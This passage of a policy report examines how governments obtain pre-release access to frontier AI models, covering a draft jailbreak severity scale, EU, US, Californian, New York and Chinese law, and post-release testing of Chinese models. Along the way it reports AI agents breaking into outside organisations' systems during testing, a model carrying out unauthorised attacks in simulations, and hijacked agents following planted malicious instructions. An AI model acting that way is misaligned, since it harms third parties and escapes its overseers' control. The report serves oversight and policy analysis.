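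Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Fable dispute might lead developers to keep more models to themselves and be less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government, since Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. In the weeks that followed, both companies gave officials more access, as might be expected because they still needed the government's goodwill. It is too early to tell whether they will be as open about weaknesses that officials don't yet know about.

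### No common scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026, there was no shared severity score for jailbreaks like the ones software companies have long used for ordinary security flaws. The terms "universal" and "narrow" describe how many tasks a jailbreak works on, not how serious it is. A narrow jailbreak could still help someone do something terrible, while a broad one might yield only what a search engine would. Developers therefore had no common way to decide which reports were urgent, and governments had no common way to decide when to act.

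After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informative, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the last. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
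- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software, or if combining the jailbreak with another made it more dangerous. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, assessors stop scoring and rate it CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

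Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, before any other tool could, would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon finding would also be CJS-0. The officials who believed it unlocked Mythos-level abilities would have scored it far higher. The scale would not have settled this disagreement, but it would have narrowed it to a question that CAISI could test by giving the same tasks to weaker models. UK AISI's jailbreak is harder to score because the published summary does not compare the answers with those of other models.

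The draft has a weakness that favours developers, because the same dangerous answer scores lower as ordinary models improve and more people could get it elsewhere. That makes sense for judging one company's release, but a government also has to worry about the total help available to attackers. The scale also mainly measures what a jailbreak can do at the time someone reports it, and UK AISI's tests showed that two more days of work can make a difference. Anthropic presents the draft as a starting point and has asked for criticism.

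### How much CAISI's findings counted

CAISI tested both models, but higher-ranking officials decided when to restrict them. Lutnick signed the order against Anthropic, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety notes that the June executive order had not given CAISI the central role in testing either.

Kessler's testimony makes CAISI sound important to the Fable decision, but it doesn't show whether CAISI's staff had examined Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter. If CAISI considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic reports, that view is hard to reconcile with the order from its own department. But Anthropic doesn't date the tests, so CAISI may have formed that view only after the order. It may also have thought the safeguards were very strong by industry standards but not strong enough for this model.

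CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results. But days after the executive order, administration officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to reports cited by the Center for AI Safety. The only public result for Fable 5 is therefore a two-word verdict quoted by the company whose model CAISI was testing.

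## When can the law require a developer to give access?

As of December 2026, no law in force clearly lets a Western government demand a frontier model for testing before the developer puts it on the market. The EU has the strongest powers and can require deep access to a model, including its weights, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers models still in testing. California and New York mainly require developers to publish or report their own findings. China requires companies to complete a security assessment before launching a public service, but the assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot may say. How much early warning a government gets from a law depends on who has to act, whether the duty begins before release, what the developer must hand over and what happens if it refuses.

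In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies that trained very large models report the training and the results of their red-teaming. The order did not make them hand over the models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 gave officials no right to test anything either.

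### The EU's powers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These risks cover much more than the NSA's cyber threshold. The duties also apply to American companies that sell in the EU.

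The mildest power is to request information. Under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission can ask for the technical documents a provider must keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying with the AI Act. This power does not let the Commission run the model.

To require access, the EU's AI Office relies on Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, allows an evaluation to check compliance if the answers to the Office's information requests were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. A request for access must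 state its legal basis, reasons, deadline and the possible fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and permission to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for everything the company's own employees can use. It can set a minimum connection speed so that a provider can't offer an interface too slow for serious testing. A European regulator can therefore demand the full white-box access that, as far as Charnock and colleagues could find, no outside evaluator had tried on a closed model.

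When the Commission appoints an outside expert to do the testing, the regulation requires it to consider any contract the expert has had with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule the expert out, but the requirement could complicate appointments because experienced evaluators often work for developers.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. "Blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. So a company can be fined for refusing access even if its model turns out to be harmless. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn.

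### What signatories of the Code of Practice send, and when

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, explains in detail how a developer should assess its risks, something the Act does not do. Signing it is voluntary. Most leading Western AI companies have signed, but Meta has not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

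Signatories with the most advanced models send the AI Office two main documents. One is a framework that describes how the company tests its models and how much risk it will accept. The company must send the framework and any updates within five business days of giving them final approval. The other is a Model Report on each new model, with its evaluation results, its safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

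The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the rest. The full report may arrive on launch day or up to three weeks later, which is too late to patch software before the model is on sale. The Code also calls for independent outside testing in many cases, but the developer arranges it, and the Office sees the results rather than the model.

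### Whether the powers reach an unreleased model

The Commission may at least know that a new model exists, because a developer has to notify it within two weeks of a model passing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so this notice can arrive months before release.

It is much less clear whether the Commission can ask to test the model before release. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for such work before release. Article 92 covers general-purpose AI models, so a developer could argue that it does not yet allow the AI Office to evaluate the model.

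The Commission can argue that the Act covers at least some unreleased models. The duty to give notice would make little sense otherwise, and the Act's preamble calls for developers to evaluate the riskiest models before they first sell them. The July regulation also lets the Commission take urgent measures that include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", but only if it already has preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. An implementing regulation also can't widen the law it implements, so this wording doesn't settle how far Article 92 reaches.

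If only a developer's own researchers use a model, the developer has the better argument against having to give the Commission access. A limited preview can change this, because the EU AI Act treats supplying a model for commercial use in the EU as putting it on the market, even if the supply is free. The Commission therefore has a reasonable case that it can ask for access before public release if the trusted partners include a German bank, for example, but a weak case if they are all American.

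The European Commission can also learn about unreleased models indirectly. A company that already sells one model in the EU must answer questions about how it meets its legal duties, and its answers may describe how it contains and tests the next one. But even where the right to evaluate is clear, the consultation and the reasoned request take time, so the procedure suits a serious concern about one model much better than routine testing of every release.

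### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first dispute over where the exemption ends is about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which broke into outside organisations' systems during testing in the summer. Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31, two days before its powers began.

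Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on October 9 that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

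The Commission doesn't have to open formal proceedings to ask for access to a model. Opening proceedings is the step that can lead to a fine. The Commission would then have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open within the month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

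Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which may help the Commission because an agent that breaks into a real company's servers is acting outside the laboratory. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and neither company planned a break-in. The exemption also covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so it would be harder to invoke for any of these models that was already on sale. The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU.

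If the Commission wins this argument, it may be able to ask about a company's internal tests before a model is launched. Otherwise, European law will have little force during that period, which is when a government most wants information.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and places the most duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their tests for catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played.

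"Deploy" here includes giving the model to another organisation to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for security firms that want to find flaws in their own software would probably count as deployment, so the report would be due before the public launch.

California's SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. This is the closest any American law comes to giving officials an early warning. But they get only the company's summary, and the law gives them no right to run the model to check it.

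Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally count an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or property loss, or if a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A break-in during a test might not qualify unless it caused such harm or the model deceived its developer.

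The state's attorney general enforces the law, and each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, a fifteenth of the EU's maximum rate. A fine for one missed report is unlikely to worry a large developer much, but a public case for misleading the state about catastrophic risk might.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't give the state a right to test unreleased models either. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York is stricter than California about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

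CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus that the law should require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a law gives governments better documents and a basis for punishing developers for false ones. But a developer that never ran a certain test has no result to report, and a state official without access to the model can't run the test instead.

### China's filing before launch

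China's main check comes before public launch. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes most general chatbots. The filing goes first to the regulator's provincial office and then to its national office.

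The company does much of the testing itself. In 2024, the national standards committee TC260 issued the technical requirements that guide these filings. They call for at least 2,000 test questions and at least 10,000 blocked keywords. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Officials can also ask about the training data and the algorithm, and the provider has to give them technical help. A company that launches without filing risks an order to correct the problem or suspend the service.

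China's filing process is a real legal barrier, but it isn't designed to measure what a model can do at its best, and it would reveal little about the abilities that worried US officials in 2026. The tests look mainly for political content, discrimination, infringement of rights and similar problems in a model's answers. A model could pass all of them and still be excellent at breaking into networks. The Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Because they regulate services, they are a poor fit for a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download. The Chinese state may have other ways to see new models.

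| Law | Who must act, and when | What the government gets | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, request for information | The provider, when the Commission asks; disputed before release | Documents and answers | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU, evaluation | The provider, when the Commission asks; disputed before release | The model, possibly with weights and source code | The same fine |
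| California's SB 53 | The developer, at deployment and on a schedule for internal use | Public reports, risk summaries, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, on similar terms | Similar reports, with incidents due in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| China's Interim Measures | The service provider, before public launch | A security assessment and details of the model | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

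### Proposals in London and Washington

Britain has no law requiring developers to give UK AISI access to their models, so the institute depends on their consent. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The government has not published a bill, though eWeek reported after the summer's incidents that ministers were considering compulsory testing before release.

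Congress is considering three serious proposals, but none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three share a basic design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access to AI companies. It would place government evaluators inside them to test models before release and before internal use, a stage that existing laws barely cover. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The bill's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI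 Safety Legislation* (2026) lists civil penalties and emergency powers for serious and immediate danger. The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2 but did not introduce it as a bill. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months, so routine testing would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

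The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is what people usually mean by licensing. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House would disagree, since it insisted during the GPT-5.6 preview that companies need no permission.

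The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent verification organisations, so the government might get a tester's report without running the model itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

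In September, Senate negotiators worked on another bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic had said in June that it wanted a legal process for stopping unsafe releases.

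The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will lapse then, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their proposals. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### What compulsion adds, and what it may cost

The most obvious gain from a legal power is that a company can no longer refuse access. The EU's experience with Anthropic's model Mythos suggests that such a power can have some effect before anyone uses it. In the spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic held back. A Commission spokesperson responded that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new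 model*. Anthropic did not agree to share the model until June, after months of requests and about two months after announcing it. The company may have had other reasons for agreeing, but the approaching August date can only have strengthened the Commission's position.

A good law also restrains the government. Anthropic complained that it got no specifics about Fable 5. By contrast, a company facing a request under Article 92 would get written reasons and a deadline, although the Commission can act faster in an emergency. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from a group of senators in August, argues that a predictable process for American testing needs a statute so that companies and their customers can "understand the rules of the road".

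A law can also make access depend less on whether a company likes the agency. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). This is hard to dispute, since a developer worried about one of its models has the most reason to keep testers away from it. But the usefulness of a right of access depends on the agency's capacity to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a legal gate in the United States would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows.

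Legal powers to require access could make companies less candid. Voluntary testing relies on informal help from the company's engineers. A regulator can demand the weights and a list of documents, but it will find it harder to make engineers talk frankly about something that looks strange. If their answers might become evidence for a fine of 3% of turnover, lawyers will want to read them first. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered their warning about encryption, but a company that expected such news to trigger a ban might wait until it was more certain.

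Requiring access by law can also make security harder. Session logs help a company spot theft or misuse, but the EU's regulation lets the Commission make a provider switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing. This is reasonable, because a company that can watch an evaluation can fix the answers being tested without fixing the underlying problem. But it leaves the Commission to protect some of the industry's most valuable files without the owner's help.

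Little evidence so far suggests that legal powers reduce cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the Commission's October requests. OpenAI had also said in August that it would keep working with the EU on its rules, though the Commission's powers were then only days old and nobody had paid a fine. The US isn't a clean comparison either, because cooperation there hasn't been purely voluntary since the Fable 5 order. Some companies might be more willing to report a weakness early if the law limited officials to published grounds for stopping a release, but they would probably be less willing if it punished every weakness they reported.

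## What can a government learn about a model it was not shown?

Most governments don't get access to a frontier model before the public does. They have no agreement with its developer, and no law in force clearly entitles them to early access. They can still test the model after release, and the developer or a better-informed ally may tell them about its abilities sooner.

### Testing after release

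CAISI has no known agreement with any Chinese developer, so it gets Chinese models when everyone else does. At the end of September 2025, it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. According to GovConExec, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks, including tests of software engineering and cybersecurity. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

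The gap in safeguards was much larger. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that in jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.

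The findings were also useful for selling American products. CAISI found that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, and Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The US government wants the world to buy American models, so it isn't a neutral judge of Chinese ones. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a sceptical laboratory in another country can download the same models and repeat the tests, which it can't do for a confidential test of an unreleased model.

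When the report came out, R1 was already about eight months old. Tests of later Chinese models followed their release more quickly:

| Model | Release | Test | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | CAISI report, end of September 2025 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | The same report | About 6 weeks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | CAISI evaluation in November 2025 | At most 24 days, to the test itself |
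| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment, about July 23, 2026 | About a week |

The two Kimi models come from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, concentrating on hacking. They used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives Kimi K3's score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, scored 24%, according to TechInformed.

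The 41 tasks involved flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The strongest comparison models achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning they could make the target run any program, on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any. If the tasks are a fair sample, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the American comparison models' 49%.

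Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole attack. That spring, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish any of the institute's multi-step simulations. Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to make downloadable, did so roughly three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

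One success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker with a copy of the model can keep trying, and at a 10% success rate, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Real attacks are harder, because a company's security staff may notice the failed attempts and respond.

The scores also need careful interpretation because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. The versions on sale have safeguards on, so a criminal would have to get past them to use the full ability measured by the 76% score. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it helped without pushback. The practical difference for an attacker is therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

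The Decoder also suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. If so, a model could do well on general tests and still be weak at hacking, so a government would need to test hacking directly.

The agencies gave up breadth to test Kimi K3 quickly. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their evaluations, and they based their overall estimate of its ability on ExploitBench alone. That estimate therefore had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

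### What downloadable weights change

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the joint assessment came out. Until then, testers could only run the model on someone else's servers. If those servers belonged to Moonshot, the testers had good reason to leave out their most sensitive questions, because the company could have read them.

A government agency that can download a model's weights avoids most of the problems of negotiated access. It can run the model on its own machines, including classified ones, without telling the developer what it asks the model. It has full white-box access and can fine-tune the model freely. It can also keep the exact version for years and rerun it when better tests exist. CAISI can therefore study a Chinese open-weight model in ways that American companies may not allow for their own products. It still needs enough computing power and engineers who can set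 the model up properly, since a badly configured copy will score too low.

Anyone, not only a government, can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a good result on safeguards means less for this kind of model. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 also helped develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts.

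A developer can try to build the protection into the model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on this method for open-weight protein models. It worked and was selective, but someone who has the missing data might be able to undo it by fine-tuning the model.

By the time an agency finds something alarming, it can't stop people from using the model. The developer can take down its own download page, but not the copies on other people's computers or the new models built from them. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's global adoption had already grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A government can still ban the model from official devices, warn businesses about it and tell defenders what to expect, but it can't have the model switched off the way Fable 5 was after the Commerce Department's order.

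The agencies had a brief chance to act sooner on Kimi K3, because the assessment came out while Moonshot still controlled the weights. But neither had the authority to make the company keep the weights private, and a finding that the model trailed its American rivals gave them little reason to ask.

Tests of closed models can give some warning about open-weight ones. In July 2026, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So if a closed model released in January has a dangerous new skill, a government might expect open-weight models to have it between May and August. This is only a rule of thumb, because some skills spread faster than others. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" sooner than expected but was well behind on browser exploits.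 Still, a government that tests the closed model early has several months to prepare before the skill appears in an open-weight model.

### When the developer tells the government

Developers sometimes tell governments about abilities that officials have not tested for. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings on their recent models and what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Both companies were also arranging for federal agencies to use the models. The staff could ask questions, but they saw only what the companies chose to present.

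The encryption findings were more important. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public.

Much of the encryption used online depends on mathematical problems that should take far too long to solve without a secret key. The newly discovered weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they affect even software without mistakes. Engineers can't patch them like ordinary flaws and have to replace the encryption method in every program and device that uses it. Replacements already exist in NIST's post-quantum standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses.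 Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to these standards, but now expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

A routine government test would probably have missed this, because nobody knew these weaknesses existed. Testers would have had to give the model open-ended research problems, let it work on them for a long time and have mathematicians check the results. The NSA has the mathematicians, but 30 days is a short time for that kind of research. The developers could start earlier and had more computing power.

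A mathematical discovery is also much easier for a government to check than a general claim that a model is safe. Once a company hands over the method, experts can follow the argument or try the attack, so the company's honesty and the quality of its tests hardly matter.

When a company reports nothing, it may have looked carefully and found no danger, not looked at all, or found something and decided to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates and their methods. Secrecy about the methods is easy to defend, and the dates might also help a rival trying to repeat the work. Without the dates, though, the public can't tell how prompt the reports were or judge how well voluntary disclosure worked.

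It is partly reassuring that two companies made such discoveries separately, because if one had kept quiet, the government might still have heard from the other. But if two companies could do it, so could a third, perhaps in a country that would rather use the weaknesses than report them. The joint statement notes that labs outside the United States are also doing research. The two companies use this to defend their testing, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Officials who asked for a pause also had a reasonable concern, since a thief could steal any new method a company develops. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun strengthening safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography.

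### When an ally passes it on

Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed to journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Anthropic had published a separate theoretical attack on next-generation cryptography that Monday, and Whitehouse said the two were "not in the same ballpark".

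Whitehouse's confidence suggests that Britain received more than a warning, though it doesn't show whether British experts saw the full method. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred them to the NSA. This is normal for shared intelligence, since the country that supplies it usually controls how others use and share it. An ally may know enough to protect its own networks but still need American permission to warn a third country.

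The two governments agreed about the danger but gave different advice. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the findings might pose a serious risk but that the danger was neither imminent nor widespread. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional". Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, which may partly explain Britain's calmer response. The NSA's advice was also for a narrower group of networks.

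Few governments are as close to the NSA as Britain's. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that runs the NCSC, has shared intelligence with the Americans since the 1940s. The encryption case therefore shows allied sharing at its best, and is little evidence of how soon a less favoured ally would hear.

### The request to let the US go first

Even Britain's access became uncertain in September 2026. ITPro reported that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review future frontier models.

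On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the US made the request because it wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models, and because the developers were American companies. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

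If the policy was old, it had not previously stopped UK AISI from testing Anthropic's models before launch. The request fits the June executive order, which puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners". While the order was being drafted, some companies feared that allied testers would have to wait, and those testers did wait for a few weeks.

The security argument is somewhat persuasive. If a model can find flaws in government software, each new group of users makes a leak more likely, and American agencies need time to fix their systems. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software, and UK AISI might find flaws that the Americans miss. Who gets access first also matters less if both governments get a reasonable amount of time before launch, but the British get none if the Americans use the whole period.

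Anthropic appeared to comply. It said publicly that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This left UK AISI worse off than a general release would have, because its staff could have bought access to a generally released model on launch day.

On September 22, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from UK AISI that month. OpenAI's response is less clear because the company declined to comment. On September 28, the institute published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's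 previous models. The institute could evidently still test OpenAI's models in some form, but the evaluation doesn't establish that it got early access to Astra.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, so American developers could again give UK AISI models before release without defying the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters account, notes that neither company nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. Anthropic did resume sharing models, since UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. It is less clear whether OpenAI has.

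### Who else had Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, UK AISI was able to test it and publish the results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as an improvement on earlier models, with the clearest gains in multi-step simulated attacks. The European Commission, by contrast, was still asking for access, and Anthropic did not agree to provide it until June.

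About 50 organisations were using the preview. Anthropic wanted to add another 70 that spring, but the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power. A foreign government wanting to join might therefore have needed to persuade Washington as well as Anthropic. It isn't clear which governments, apart from the American and British ones, had access to the model in those first weeks, but Narayan's evidence to MPs in July suggests that few, if any, did.

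Officials in Brussels, Berlin or Canberra could still learn from UK AISI's published results that a model could now complete a long attack on a simulated network. But to find out whether it could break into their own hospitals' software, they needed the model itself or help from someone who had it.

### What the national institutes share

Australia and Germany have sought closer cooperation with Britain. On May 25, UK AISI announced a deeper partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The two will work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on June 30 about developing advanced AI safely and understanding its risks.

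In April 2024, the UK and US agreed that their institutes would test models jointly, exchange staff and share access to models. The announced aims of the UK's partnership with Australia don't include model access, and UK AISI may not be free to offer it, because the models belong to developers who lend them on their own terms. Australian evaluators can therefore learn from the UK how to test frontier models, but may not get access to the models themselves.

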